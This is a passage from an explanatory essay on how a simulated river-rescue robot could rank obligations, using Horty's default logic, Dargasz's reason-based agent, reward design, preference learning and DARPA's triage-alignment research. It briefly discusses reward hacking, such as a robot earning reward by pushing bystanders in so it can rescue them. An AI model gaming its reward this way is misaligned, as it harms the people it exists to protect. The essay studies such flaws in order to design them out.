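Ben and Carla are together in the east, and Anna is alone in the west. Different ways of combining the chances then lead to different lotteries. Let $p$ be the probability that the robot goes east.

| How the chances combine | What the robot maximises | Best $p$ | Equivalent rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | $(1-p) + 2p$ | 1 | Save the larger number |
| Product | $(1-p)\,p^2$ | 2/3 | Individualist lottery |
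| Minimum | $\min(1-p,\,p)$ | 1/2 | Coin toss |

The proposals by Taurek and Timmermann correspond to simple formulas. The softened rule with the exponential curve lies in between. Under this rule, the robot goes east with probability 0.85 if $k$ is 1, and 0.53 if $k$ is 10.

Ordinary Q-learning can't maximise the product or the minimum directly, because neither is an average of rewards from single runs. One workaround is to train the robot repeatedly with a weighted sum, each time raising the weight of whoever has the lower chance of rescue, and to keep all the resulting policies. The robot then picks one at random for each emergency. This mixture is fair even though each policy on its own may always favour the same side.

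Keeping the lottery out of the reward is simpler. When people fall in, a random number generator draws a name, the robot observes the result, and the robot is rewarded for going to that person first. A deterministic policy is then enough. The designer can switch between the individualist lottery (one lot per person) and the coin toss (one lot per place) without changing the reward.

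## Writing priorities as default rules

With the right weights, a robot will go to Ben before Anna, but its trained network keeps no record of why. It may have gone because Ben had less time left, because he was closer, or because it was on duty as his lifeguard. A designer can instead write such decisions as rules that anybody can read, and use the reward only to train the movements. Dargasz's reason-based agent works this way, with one rule for rescuing and one for not pushing, and her thesis proposes a way to extend the rules to different kinds of moral patient.

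Philosophers often treat reasons as facts that count for or against an action, such as the fact that somebody is drowning. Knoks and Slavkovik, in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026), ask whether a reward can serve as a reason, and they find two difficulties. First, there are usually several reasons for and against an action, but the agent receives a single number for it. Second, reasons differ in kind, as a promise differs from a harm, whereas numbers can always be added. They grant that several reward functions partly solve this, because each can represent a different reason.

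They also welcome approaches that explain an overall verdict by the reasons behind it. In their example, someone breaks a promise to meet a friend for dinner in order to save a drowning child. The promise is the weaker reason, but it still helps explain why the friend deserves an apology. Unlike a single sum of rewards, a list of rules keeps a record of the outweighed reason.

### When a rule binds

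Dargasz takes her logic from the philosopher John Horty. In *Reasons as Defaults*, Horty (2012) gives a precise account of how reasons interact to support an action or a conclusion. His central idea, also presented in his talk slides *Developing Default Logic as a Theory of Reasons*, is that default rules provide the reasons. He writes such a rule as $X \to Y$, and when it applies, $X$ is a reason for $Y$.

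A default theory consists of a set of facts $W$, a set of default rules $D$ and a priority order $<$, where $\delta < \delta'$ means that rule $\delta'$ is stronger than rule $\delta$. The order can leave some pairs of rules unranked.

Suppose Ben is in the water and Anna is standing on the bridge, directly in the robot's way. $W$ contains both facts, and also the fact that the robot can't meet both of its obligations. Dargasz's agent works out this last fact by checking whether any available move meets both. The obligation to rescue allows only the move the rescue policy picks, and the obligation not to push allows every move the agent considers safe.

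Horty calls any set of rules that a reasoner might accept a scenario. Let $\text{Conc}(S)$ be the conclusions of the rules in scenario $S$, let $\text{Prem}(\delta)$ be the premise of rule $\delta$, and let $\vdash$ mean "logically implies". In Dargasz's version of the definitions, a rule $\delta$ is, relative to $S$,

- triggered if $W \cup \text{Conc}(S) \vdash \text{Prem}(\delta)$, so that its premise holds;
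- conflicted if $W \cup \text{Conc}(S) \vdash \neg\text{Conc}(\delta)$, so that the rules in $S$ already rule out its conclusion;
- defeated if some triggered rule $\delta'$ is stronger and $W \cup \text{Conc}(\delta') \vdash \neg\text{Conc}(\delta)$;
- binding if it is triggered and neither conflicted nor defeated.

A scenario is proper if it contains exactly the rules that bind relative to it:

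$$S = \text{Binding}(S)$$

Two rules give four possible scenarios. If the robot accepts neither rule, both bind, so the empty scenario leaves out rules that belong in it. If it accepts both, their conclusions together contradict the facts, and both rules count as conflicted. If it accepts only the rescue rule, that rule binds and the rule against pushing is conflicted. If it accepts only the rule against pushing, that rule binds and the rescue rule is conflicted. Without a ranking, therefore, there are two proper scenarios, one for each rule. If the rescue rule is stronger, it defeats the rule against pushing, and the only proper scenario is the one containing just the rescue rule.

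The review of Horty's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews illustrates the same pattern with Richard Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican. Under one default, he is a pacifist if he is a Quaker, and under another, he is not a pacifist if he is a Republican. An extension is everything that follows from the facts and the conclusions of a proper scenario. Ranking the Quaker default higher leaves only one extension, in which Nixon is a pacifist.

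On Horty's slides, a stronger rule defeats a weaker one only if their conclusions contradict each other without any added facts. That works for "Nixon is a pacifist" and "Nixon is not a pacifist", but not for rescuing Ben and sparing Anna, which are incompatible only because of where Anna is standing. Dargasz also counts contradictions that depend on the facts. Without that change, the robot would still have two proper scenarios to choose from, even with the rescue rule ranked higher.

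Horty adds that a proper scenario must not rest on rules that support themselves. Otherwise, the rule "if $A$, then $A$" would justify believing $A$ without evidence. Some theories also have no proper scenario. For example, if one rule concludes $A$ and a stronger rule concludes not-$A$ from $A$, accepting the first rule triggers the second, which defeats the first. Neither problem can arise with Dargasz's rules as long as their ranking is fixed, because their premises are facts about the river and never other obligations. Theories with several proper scenarios are harder to avoid, and *Reasons as Defaults* discusses them in a separate section.

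### A near animal and a far person

To add animals to the bridge world, Dargasz proposes three rules:

- the general rule: if a living being is in the water, rescue living beings;
- the person rule: if a person is in the water, rescue persons;
- the animal rule: if an animal is in the water, rescue animals.

She hasn't tested this proposal. The results below follow from the definitions alone.

Suppose a dog is two steps west of the robot and Ben is five steps east, and each rule requires the robot to act as quickly as possible. The quickest way to rescue both starts with the dog, so the general rule and the animal rule both send the robot west. The person rule sends the robot east, so that rule conflicts with the other two, which don't conflict with each other.

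The table shows which rules bind for every scenario the robot might accept. In the last column, the person rule is stronger than the other two. A scenario is proper when the binding rules are the same as the accepted rules.

| Rules accepted | Rules that bind without a ranking | Rules that bind with the person rule first |
|---|---|---|
| None | All three | Person |
| General | General and animal | None |
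| Animal | General and animal | None |
| General and animal | General and animal | None |
| Person | Person | Person |
| Person with one or both of the others | None | None |

Without a ranking, two scenarios are proper: the general rule with the animal rule, and the person rule alone. If the person rule is ranked first, only the second scenario is proper, and the robot goes to Ben. Once he is safe, no person is in the water, so the person rule is no longer triggered. The general rule and the animal rule then bind again, and the robot turns back for the dog without a further rule.

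The person rule must rank above the general rule as well as the animal rule. If the general rule is unranked, accepting it alone is also a proper scenario, because nothing defeats it. The robot then has to choose between the person rule and the general rule, and if it follows the general rule, it goes to the dog. In Dargasz's example, the agent learns both rankings from a single correction by the judge.

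The agent also has to record conflicts in pairs. Dargasz's formula collects all the conflicting obligations and adds the single fact that the robot can't meet all of them. This makes no difference with two obligations, and her experiments never involved more. With three, the agent would treat any two as compatible, and each of the three pairs of rules would form a proper scenario. Two of those pairs would require the robot to move west and east at once. Ranking the person rule first wouldn't help, because rescuing Ben would no longer rule out either of the other obligations on its own. Her definition of conflict compares two obligations at a time, so the formula is probably a slip.

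Priority for persons has a harsh result when the dog is on the way to Ben. Suppose the dog is two steps east of the robot and Ben is five. All three rules require the same first two moves. When the robot reaches the dog, the general rule and the animal rule require it to stop and pull the dog out, but the person rule requires it to go on. The person rule takes priority, so the robot leaves the dog and comes back for it later, even though stopping would have delayed Ben's rescue by only one step.

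Dargasz keeps the general rule because it covers any living being for which the agent has no separate rule. It would also cover a swimmer the robot can't identify, but a person the robot fails to recognise would then rank below every person it does recognise. A cautious designer could have the robot treat an unidentified swimmer as a person until it can see better.

### From classes to individuals

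A designer who wants the robot to pursue Anna in particular can write the rule "if Anna is in the water, rescue Anna", and similar rules for Ben and Carla. A stranger triggers none of these, so the designer must still keep the general rule.

In Dargasz's current design, every rule needs its own neural network, so having one rule per person would mean training a network for each person. She suggests separating the action in a rule from its object, so that the same network could handle rescuing both people and animals. Rules for individual people would be hard to implement without this separation.

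A fixed ranking of these rules would put Anna before Ben in every emergency. That may suit a bodyguard, but designers more often want priority to depend on the situation, for example on who will drown first. Knoks and Slavkovik make a similar criticism of reinforcement learning with a fixed order of values. Such an order gives a reason the same relative importance everywhere, whereas philosophers commonly hold that a promise can matter less than someone's welfare in one situation and more in another.

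Horty solves this by letting rules have conclusions about the ranking itself. In a variable priority theory, the order is no longer a separate part. Statements of the form $\delta \prec \delta'$, meaning that $\delta'$ is stronger, can appear among the facts and as conclusions of rules. The facts also include the logic of ranking: if one rule is stronger than another, the reverse is false, and the ranking carries over from one pair to the next. A scenario then produces its own order:

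$$\delta <_S \delta' \quad\text{exactly when}\quad W \cup \text{Conc}(S) \vdash \delta \prec \delta'$$

The robot has to accept a set of rules that passes the earlier test under the priority order those same rules imply. A scenario that meets this condition is called proper.

Suppose Anna has eight steps left and Ben has 15, and the robot is on duty as Ben's lifeguard. They are in opposite directions. The designer writes five rules:

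| Name | If | Then normally |
|---|---|---|
| Anna's rule | Anna is in the water | Rescue Anna |
| Ben's rule | Ben is in the water | Rescue Ben |
| Deadline rule | Anna has less time left than Ben | Anna's rule is stronger than Ben's |
| Assignment rule | The robot is on duty for Ben | Ben's rule is stronger than Anna's |
| Precedence rule | Always | The deadline rule is stronger than the assignment rule |

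Without the precedence rule, there are two proper scenarios. One contains Anna's rule and the deadline rule, and the other contains Ben's rule and the assignment rule. Each is consistent because the priority it accepts supports the rescue it accepts. The precedence rule removes the second scenario, since the deadline rule now defeats the assignment rule. The remaining scenario contains Anna's rule, the deadline rule and the precedence rule. An extended Nixon example on Horty's slides has the same structure, with a rule that decides between two competing rules about priority.

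If Anna and Ben have the same amount of time left, the deadline rule doesn't apply, and the assignment determines who comes first. The designer doesn't have to write out every pair of people, because a rule such as "whoever has less time left comes first" can serve as a template that the program fills in with names.

Like any ranking by urgency, this template can send the robot after somebody it can no longer save, such as Anna when she has two steps left and is four steps away. Horty's logic allows a fix he calls exclusion, where one rule can take another rule out so that it can't be triggered. The designer could add that a person's rule is out if the robot can't reach that person in time, and the robot would then go to Ben. Ranking Anna's rule last would also send the robot to Ben, but the robot would still have an obligation to try for Anna afterwards. Ranking her rule last seems safer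 than excluding it when the robot can only guess how long she will last.

Some philosophers think of excluding a rule as an extreme way of weakening it. Horty objects that excluding a rule would then also exclude every weaker rule. In his example, a captain orders a soldier to do something, a major orders him not to, and a colonel orders him to ignore the major. The captain's order stands, although it is weaker than the major's. The same should hold in the river case, where the agent should still be obligated to rescue a dog nearby when nobody can reach the person.

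Exclusion could also enforce a ban on personal features, like the one in the German rules for automated cars. Horty borrows a case from the philosopher Joseph Raz in which Colin has promised to consider only his son's interests when choosing the boy's school. One rule excludes every reason that doesn't concern those interests. A designer could likewise exclude every rule that ranks people by age, including rules that the robot picks up later.

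The definition of defeat causes a problem when three people are in the water. Suppose Anna's deadline comes first, then Ben's, then Carla's. Anna and Carla are together in the east, and Ben is in the west. Anna's rule defeats Ben's, but Ben's rule is still triggered and stronger than Carla's, so it defeats Carla's. Only Anna's rescue rule binds, and the robot goes east with no binding obligation to Carla. If one pull brings both women out, the flaw does not harm the rescue, but the robot's list of reasons for going east will omit the obligation to Carla. The designer could fix this by letting a rule defeat others only if it is itself undefeated.

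### Two people against one

Suppose Anna is alone in the west, Ben and Carla are together in the east, and the robot can reach only one place in time. Each person has a rule, and the rules are unranked. Anna's rule conflicts with the other two, which require the same moves. There are two proper scenarios, one containing Anna's rule and the other containing Ben's and Carla's.

Horty describes several ways to proceed when a theory has more than one proper scenario. A reasoner can accept every obligation that follows from at least one proper scenario, but then the robot ought to rescue Anna and also ought to rescue the other two, and it can't do both. A more cautious reasoner accepts only what follows from every proper scenario, so the robot ought to rescue either Anna or the pair but has no guidance about which. The reasoner can also pick one scenario, which Horty calls sensible but hard to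 turn into a rule of inference.

Dargasz's agent picks a proper scenario at random. She presents this as a way to avoid the inaction of Buridan's ass, which starves because it can't choose between two equally attractive piles of hay. Here, Anna has a one-half chance of being rescued, and so do Ben and Carla. Even with fifty people on the log, there would be only two proper scenarios, so Anna's chance would still be one half. The robot would in effect toss a coin, as Taurek proposed, even if its designers didn't intend to follow him.

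The designer can also get other results within the logic. If the robot draws a name and follows the scenario that contains that person's rule, it runs the individualist lottery, and the pair's chance rises to two thirds. If a priority rule ranks the larger group's rules higher, the robot always goes east, as it would under a per-rescue reward. A designer who leaves the random choice in place as a technical detail has therefore taken a side in the moral debate about whether numbers should count.

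The designer should weight the draw by the number of people, not the number of rules. If the general rule also points east, the eastern scenario contains three rules and the western one contains one. A draw among rules would then give the pair a three-quarters chance of rescue, even though no additional person is in the water.

Even the plain random choice can depend on details that have nothing to do with anyone's claim to rescue. Suppose Ben is four steps due east, and Carla is three steps east and one step south. The robot could set off east for both of them. But if the policy for reaching Carla starts with the step south, no first move fits both obligations, and Dargasz's test treats this as a conflict. There are then three proper scenarios, one for each person, and the chance that the robot sets off towards Ben and Carla rises from one half to two thirds. A better test would check whether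 some plan could save both people, not only whether the next moves coincide.

The algorithm in the thesis also makes a new random choice at every step. Suppose each place is four steps away and everyone can wait ten steps. A robot that keeps redrawing its direction wanders back and forth, taking 16 steps on average to reach either place, and has about a 55 percent chance of reaching nobody in time. The problem would disappear once the judge ranked the rules, but a designer who wants a lottery has to make the robot keep its first draw until the rescue is over.

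### Quickly, in time or eventually

So far, every rescue rule has required the robot to rescue people as quickly as possible. Dargasz compares this with two weaker obligations, to rescue people before they drown and to rescue them eventually.

| Obligation | What it allows | Someone who is stuck in the water but can't drown |
|---|---|---|
| As quickly as possible | Only the move that the rescue policy picks | The robot must go at once |
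| Before they drown | Any move that leaves enough time | No obligation |
| Eventually | Any delay that comes to an end | The robot must go at some point |

In computer science, "nobody ever drowns" is a safety property, which means that a violation happens at a definite moment and nothing later can undo it. "Everyone eventually gets out" is a liveness property, which the robot can still satisfy however long the person has been waiting. "The robot never pushes anyone in" is also a safety property, but Dargasz points out that the robot could satisfy that rule by staying away, whereas it has to step in to prevent a drowning.

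Each obligation has a drawback when it stands alone. The obligation to be quick leaves no room for anything else, so it conflicts with not pushing whenever somebody blocks the bridge. The obligation to prevent drowning gives the robot no reason to help a person who is stuck and cold but in no danger. An obligation to help eventually allows needless waiting. Dargasz therefore suggests that the robot learn two rescue rules and place the rule against pushing between them. From strongest to weakest, the order is:

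1. Rescue people before they drown.
2. Do not push anyone in.
3. Rescue people as quickly as possible.

Suppose the robot can reach Ben at step 5 if it pushes Anna off the bridge, and at step 6 if it waits for her to move. If Ben has eight steps left, waiting satisfies the first two rules, and the second rule, against pushing, defeats the third, so the robot waits. If he has only five steps left, waiting would let him drown, so the first rule defeats the second and the robot pushes.

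The same idea softens the priority of persons over animals. Suppose the dog is two steps west and will drown at step 8, while Ben is five steps east and can hold on until step 15. If the robot must rescue persons as quickly as possible, it reaches Ben at step 5 and could not get back to the dog until step 12, four steps too late. The designer could instead rank saving persons before they drown first, saving animals before they drown second, and speed third. The robot would then fetch the dog first and still reach Ben at step 9, so both survive. It would leave the dog if fetching it put Ben in danger, but not merely to get Ben out of the water sooner.

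To follow such rules, the robot would need an estimate of how long each person has left, which Dargasz's robot doesn't have.

### Chances and thresholds

The main objection to ranked rules, which Dargasz raises herself, is that they ignore probabilities. Her agent ranks rescuing above not pushing whether a person in the water has a 10 or 30 percent chance of drowning at each step, even though most of its rescues fail at 30 percent. She compares this with the charge of fanaticism against strict moral rules, which some people would follow even if doing so led to catastrophe.

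In a version of the scene with Anna on the bridge, each person in the water drowns with probability 0.3 at each step. If the robot waits for Anna to move, it reaches Ben at step 6, when he has a 12 percent chance of still being alive. If it pushes her in and hurries on, it reaches him at step 5, when his chance is 17 percent. By the time it gets back to Anna, at step 9, she has a 6 percent chance. Under the fixed ranking, the robot pushes Anna, which raises Ben's chance by five percentage points but makes her death almost certain.

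The existing rescue policy would help Ben even less. It goes to the nearest person first, so after the push it would stop for a step to pull Anna out and reach Ben at step 6, the same step as if it had waited.

Dargasz also sees an advantage in ignoring probabilities. An agent that maximises expected reward might change its behaviour when the chance of drowning rises from 10 to 11 percent, even though the difference has little moral importance and nobody chose that threshold. An agent with a fixed ranking has no such threshold. But she accepts that a judge may want expected outcomes to matter, and considers two ways to include them.

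One option is to relax what counts as a rescue. The robot would treat any move as fulfilling its obligation if the expected reward for the rescue stays above some threshold. Dargasz worries that this would make the robot's explanations misleading. Onlookers would see the robot waiting on the bridge while somebody drowned, but its rules would show no conflict because waiting would count as hurrying to the rescue.

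She prefers to put the threshold in the premise of a rule about priorities. If the robot has a move that pushes nobody and still leaves the expected reward for the rescue above a threshold $\tau$, the rule against pushing is stronger; otherwise, the rescue rule is stronger. (The formulas in the thesis reverse the two conclusions; this paragraph follows her description.) Anyone who reads the rules can then see the threshold, and the robot's explanation includes it.

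The premise should compare the threshold $\tau$ with Ben's chance of surviving if the robot waits, though, rather than with the expected reward, which is discounted and so also depends on how soon the robot reaches him. Let the discount factor be 0.9 and $\tau$ be 0.4. Suppose Ben is certain to survive, and the robot will reach him at step 9 if it waits for Anna. The expected reward is 0.387, which is below the threshold, so the robot pushes her to save a single step. Now suppose it would reach him at step 3 after waiting, but he has only a 60 percent chance of lasting that long. The expected reward is 0.437, so the robot waits, even if pushing would save him for certain.

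Even then, a low chance can mean that waiting is dangerous or that the rescue is hopeless anyway. In the scene where Ben has a 12 percent chance if the robot waits, a threshold of 50 percent makes the rescue rule stronger, so the robot pushes Anna in even though this raises Ben's chance by only five percentage points. A better premise would be based on how much waiting lowers his chance. With a limit of ten percentage points, the robot would wait in that scene. It would push if Ben were certain to survive until step 5 and certain to drown at step 6.

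That limit still doesn't account for how likely Anna is to drown after the push. The designer can add her risk to the premise, but the more outcomes a premise compares, the more the rule resembles the expected reward calculation it was meant to replace. A limit also brings back a switching point. With a limit of ten percentage points, the robot waits if waiting lowers Ben's chance of survival by 9.9 points and pushes if waiting lowers it by 10.1. Unlike a switching point hidden in a reward function, this one is chosen explicitly, so whoever chose it can be asked to defend it.

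Dargasz wants the moral judge, rather than the programmer, to set any thresholds, just as the judge supplies the rules. She insists that the judge must be free to set none, so that the robot doesn't have to weigh outcomes. She leaves open how a judge who comments on one case at a time could teach the robot a numerical threshold.

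## Teaching the priorities and training behaviour to match

Dargasz's agent starts with no rules for rescuing people and animals and learns them from corrections, one case at a time, though a designer could also write them by hand. Separately, its networks learn from rewards how to move. A correction can therefore change what the agent ought to do without changing what it does.

### One correction, step by step

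In *Acting for the Right Reasons*, the agent receives labels at every step, which are the morally relevant facts that hold in the current state, such as "a person is in the water". The agent works out the proper scenarios, picks one at random if there are several, and acts on it. The moral judge then looks at the state, the labels and the action. If the judge finds no fault, it returns nothing. Otherwise it accuses the agent by returning a pair $(\varphi, X)$, where $\varphi$ is the obligation that the agent broke and $X$ is the label that gave rise to it.

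Let $S^*$ be the scenario the agent has just acted on. In Dargasz's procedure, the agent responds to a correction as follows:

1. It forms the rule $X \to \varphi$ and adds it if it is missing.
2. It ranks this rule above every rule in $S^*$.
3. It extends the ranking so that if one rule is above a second and the second is above a third, the first is also above the third.

Suppose a dog is in the water two steps west of the robot and Ben is in the water five steps east. The agent knows the general rule, the person rule and the animal rule but has not ranked them. It happens to accept the general rule and the animal rule, and takes a step west. The judge returns "rescue persons", with the reason "a person is in the water". The agent already has that rule, so it adds no new one. The general rule and the animal rule are both in $S^*$, so the agent now ranks the person rule above both. At the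 next step only the person rule binds, and the robot turns round. It reaches Ben at step 7 instead of step 5, and it will go to the person first from then on.

An agent that had only the general rule would have added the person rule and ranked it above the general one. The judge might then never need to teach the animal rule, because the general rule already sends the robot to a dog that is alone in the water.

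The agent learns a ranking only by making a mistake. If it happens to pick the person rule, the judge has nothing to correct and the rules stay unranked. But it picks at random again at every step, so after ten steps with an unresolved conflict, the chance that it has never picked wrongly is below 0.1 percent. After 100 runs of feedback, Dargasz's robot had both rules for the bridge world in the intended order.

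### Corrections that go too far

Dargasz presents it as a guarantee that, after a correction, the agent will reason as the judge did in every later situation with the same labels. That makes the robot predictable, but it also means the robot applies the ranking to cases the judge never considered. Suppose Ben is ten steps east and will drown after four steps, while the dog is two steps west and will drown after eight steps. The labels are the same as before, so the robot walks east. Ben drowns at step 4. The robot turns back and reaches the dog's position at step 10, two steps after the dog drowned. It could have saved the dog at step 2 by going west first.

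A sensible judge would object and return "rescue animals", with the reason "an animal is in the water". The agent would then rank the animal rule above the person rule. But the procedure as written never removes a ranking, so the earlier correction would still apply and each rule would outrank the other.

Under the logic's definitions, the two rules defeat each other the next time they conflict, and the person rule also defeats the general rule. No rule binds, so the only proper scenario is the empty one. The robot concludes that it has no obligation and continues its delivery while Ben and the dog are in the water. Further corrections can't repair this, because the agent has acted on no rule and so has nothing to rank the corrected rule above. However, Dargasz's program stores the ranking as data on the links of a graph and may overwrite the older entry, in which case the robot would follow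 whichever correction came last.

The judge in this example is consistent. The verdict depends on whether the robot can reach Ben in time, and the agent has no label for that. The reason has to be one of the agent's labels, so the choice of labels limits what the judge can teach. With a label for "an animal is in the water and no person can be reached in time", the judge could teach a new rule that outranks the person rule only in such cases, without creating a circle. Likewise, nobody can teach the robot to prioritise Anna, or whoever fell in first, unless it has labels for those facts.

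A circle can also arise when the labels are adequate, because the agent ranks the corrected rule above everything in $S^*$, including rules that had nothing to do with the mistake. For example, suppose the judge thinks that not pushing matters more than rescuing, and the robot so far knows only the rule against pushing. The robot carries on with its delivery while one person is in the water and another is on a bridge far from the robot. The judge tells it to rescue. The agent adds the rescue rule and ranks it above the rule against pushing, although the judge never compared the two. When the robot later pushes someone off the bridge to reach a swimmer, the judge's next correction adds the opposite ranking, which completes a circle. This doesn't happen in Dargasz's experiments because her judge ranks rescuing first.

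Both faults are fairly simple to fix. The agent could rank the corrected rule above only the rules that conflict with it in the case at hand. It could also refuse any ranking that would create a cycle, show the judge the two cases, and ask which fact distinguishes them.

### A correct rule and the wrong person

Suppose the labels are now good enough, and the judge has taught the robot to rescue Anna before Ben. Ben is two steps west and Anna is five steps east. If both rules use the rescue policy that Dargasz trained on the state reward, the robot still goes to Ben.

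The ranking fails because the agent detects conflicts by comparing the moves that the obligations require. Both rules use the same network, so "rescue Anna" and "rescue Ben" both require a step west. The agent therefore finds no conflict, accepts both rules and never uses their ranking. Dargasz's program can display which obligations the agent treats as binding, but here it would show "rescue Anna" while the robot walked towards Ben.

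More feedback doesn't help, because Dargasz's program ignores feedback about a rule that the agent has already recognised. Otherwise, the update would rank the rule above itself. The judge returns "rescue Anna" again, but the agent had already accepted that obligation. In her experiments, the judge therefore keeps objecting that the robot should have gone to whoever fell in first, without changing how the robot moves.

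This is unavoidable because Dargasz trained the rescue network for 3,000 runs, with a reward she had written by hand, before the judge gave any feedback. She acknowledges that preparing the networks in advance contradicts the aim of an agent that learns new rules while in use. She would prefer an agent that creates a network for each new rule, trains it alongside the others, and gives it control whenever the rule is binding. "Rescue Anna" would then have its own network, but somebody would still have to supply a reward for rescuing Anna and not for the river being empty.

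### Telling the policy whom to rescue

An agent can follow a rule to rescue a particular person only if the network that carries out the rule can be directed at that person. Training a separate network for every rule makes this possible, but at 3,000 runs each, ten people would need 30,000 runs, and a change to the map might require the designer to repeat them all. Dargasz proposes a single network for each type of action, which would avoid training one for every rule, but she does not specify whether the network would receive the identity of the one to be rescued. Without it, the person rule and the animal rule would always prescribe the same move, so the agent would never encounter the conflict that teaches it to put persons first.

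Goal-conditioned reinforcement learning trains a single policy that takes its goal as an extra input. The network estimates $Q(s,a,g)$, the return from action $a$ in state $s$ when the goal is to rescue $g$. It learns by ordinary Q-learning, and its reward is the entry for $g$ in the per-person reward, which is 1 when the robot pulls $g$ out and 0 otherwise. Each run ends when $g$ is out of the water or has drowned.

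The designer doesn't have to weigh this entry against the others, because the rules determine whose entry counts. If the target is Anna, who is five steps east, going straight to her earns $0.9^5 = 0.590$, while first fetching Ben from two steps west earns $0.9^9 = 0.387$. The robot goes to Anna however close Ben is. It also gains nothing by pushing bystanders in and pulling them out, since only rescuing the target earns a reward. It may still knock somebody off a bridge to save a step, so the rule against pushing is still necessary.

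Dargasz's networks take in the world as a stack of grids that mark positions. A designer could add one more grid with a 1 on the target's tile and 0 everywhere else, so the network wouldn't have to recognise Anna. The reasoning part of the agent would store the names, record who fell in first, and move the mark as that person drifted. The robot could then follow the judge's rule about the first person to fall in. But if the tracking confuses Anna with Ben, the robot will go to the wrong person.

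During training, the designer should draw the target at random from the people in the water. If the target were always the nearest swimmer, the network could earn the full reward while ignoring the extra input. Hindsight relabelling lets the network learn more from each run. If the robot was supposed to fetch Anna but pulled out Ben, the program stores the run twice, as a failure to rescue Anna and as a successful rescue of Ben.

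| Design | Rescue networks for ten named people | Can the agent detect that "rescue Anna" and "rescue Ben" conflict? | When a stranger falls in |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network per rule | 10 | Yes | Needs a general rule with its own network |
| One shared network without a target | 1 | No | Goes to the nearest person |
| One shared network with a target | 1 | Yes | Can go to the stranger once it has located them |

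The target reward makes the robot ignore everyone except its current target. If Ben is directly on the way to Anna, stopping for him lowers the reward for rescuing her from 0.590 to 0.531, so the robot walks past him. The designer can correct this in the rules, for example by making Ben the first target whenever stopping for him would not endanger Anna.

### Learning the reward instead of writing it

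A hand-written target reward can still miss part of what the judge means by a rescue. Dargasz's judge, for example, expects the robot to stay off occupied bridges on its way. Dargasz also considers deriving the reward from human feedback or from temporal logic formulas.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people typically compare pairs of recorded runs, and a program fits a reward model to their choices. A common assumption is that a person prefers run 1 to run 2 with probability

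$$\frac{e^{\hat R_1}}{e^{\hat R_1} + e^{\hat R_2}}$$

where $\hat R_1$ and $\hat R_2$ are the model's total rewards for the two runs. A difference of 2 corresponds to a preference in 88 percent of comparisons. The robot then trains on the fitted model. Dargasz likes this approach because the judge could shape both the rules and the behaviour. But the reward model has the same blind spots as the rules. Suppose it receives only current positions, and the judge always prefers the run that saves whoever fell in first. If that is the nearer person in half the comparisons and the farther one in the other half, the best fit gives both runs the same reward, and the robot learns nothing about the order.

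Linear temporal logic describes sequences of events with operators such as "always", "eventually" ($\mathsf{F}$) and "until" ($\mathsf{U}$). Let $a$ mean "Anna is safely out" and $b$ "Ben is safely out". The formula

$$(\neg b \;\mathsf{U}\; a) \wedge \mathsf{F}\,b$$

requires Ben to stay in the water until Anna is out, and to get out eventually. A program can translate such a formula into a small machine that tracks progress and pays a reward once, when the robot completes the task. Dargasz expects this approach to reduce reward hacking, and in this example it does, because pushing Ben back in after his rescue earns nothing.

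The formula's author might also overlook that if Ben drowns, nothing can satisfy the formula any more, so the robot loses its incentive to save Anna. The state reward given only for a complete rescue has the same defect. Rewarding each half of the formula separately restores the incentive, but then the designer has to weigh one reward against the other.

Dargasz sees a trade-off between formulas, which leave the robot free to find better strategies than a person would think of, and feedback, which favours strategies that people readily accept. She suggests starting with formulas and refining them through feedback.

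Peschl (2021), in *Aligning AI with Human Norms*, describes multi-objective reinforced active learning (MORAL), a method from Delft University of Technology that learns from several people. It first uses inverse reinforcement learning to find, for each demonstrator, a reward function that would explain their behaviour. A user then compares pairs of outcomes, and after each comparison the method updates a probability distribution over the weights that combine these functions. Peschl tested the method in two small simulated worlds, one a burning warehouse. He reports that combining demonstrations with comparisons was more efficient than using either alone.

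In the river example, a few well-chosen questions could narrow down Ben's weight, with Anna's fixed at 1 and a discount factor of 0.9. The thresholds below come from the earlier calculation for the weighted sum.

- The user wants Ben first when Anna is two steps away and he is five. His weight must be above 2.6.
- The user wants Anna first when she is one step away and Ben is nine. His weight must be below 10.4.
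- The user refuses to let Anna drown merely to get Ben out four steps sooner. His weight must be below about 4.

A weight of 3 would satisfy this user. Someone who wanted Ben first at every distance would keep raising the lower limit, and no single weight would satisfy them. MORAL therefore suits judges who accept trade-offs, while a judge with a strict ranking needs rules and a policy that accepts a target. The method also gives its participants unequal power, because the demonstrators supply the norms but the user who answers the questions decides how much each norm counts.

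### Copying the decisions of medics

The largest effort to learn such priorities from people is In the Moment, a programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency. It concerns wounded soldiers, and DARPA (2022) planned for it to run for three and a half years, with a first phase of 24 months on triage in small units. One team would develop a score for how closely an algorithm's decisions match a particular person's, another would run the evaluation, and another would advise on law and ethics. The programme focuses on difficult decisions. According to Army Technology, its manager, Matt Turek, defines these as decisions on which trusted decision-makers disagree.

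Because there is no correct answer to learn from, researchers describe each decision-maker by a few attributes. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) presents triage scenarios in which each answer expresses a high or low degree of one of six attributes, including fairness, risk aversion and moral desert (giving weight to what patients deserve). *ALIGN* (2025) gives an example in which an attribute changes who is treated first. A thief and the person who tried to stop him are both hurt, the thief more seriously. Without further instructions, a language model chooses to treat the thief first. When prompted for high moral desert, it chooses the other person and cites that person's "moral merit".

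The most detailed results are in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, a set of slides by the programme's evaluation team (McVay, de Visser and colleagues). The team measured four attributes in 64 military medical staff, most of them combat medics: how much each person tends to favour patients who are not to blame for the situation, favour members of their own unit, protect their own safety, and search for further casualties instead of staying with current ones. The team then showed each participant decisions by AI systems that matched the participant's profile to different degrees.

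Participants trusted a system more when its decisions were closer to their own. The effect was modest, with a correlation of about 0.22, which would account for roughly 5 percent of the variation in trust. It was much clearer when participants had to choose a system to delegate to, where they picked the matched system over the unadjusted one 85 percent of the time.

British researchers repeated the approach in October 2025 with medics in Colchester and at Brize Norton. They added two attributes, the patient's likely quality of life and length of life, and told participants only afterwards that the decisions they had reviewed came from AI. *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, published in March 2026 by Dstl, the British defence laboratory that took part, describes the design but gives no results. The American programme has moved on to cybersecurity. Its second phase began in April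 2025 and aims for delegation without a human in the loop, according to *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* by Kitware, one of the contractors.

These experiments show that a system can adopt one person's priorities and that doing so makes that person more willing to rely on it. They don't show that the priorities are good, and they didn't include patients' views. A robot matched to a lifeguard who favours his own colleagues would rescue strangers last, and the lifeguard would probably trust it more for doing so. The systems also choose from written options, so a river robot that adopted a medic's ranking would still need a rescue policy able to act on it.

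### Who may act as judge

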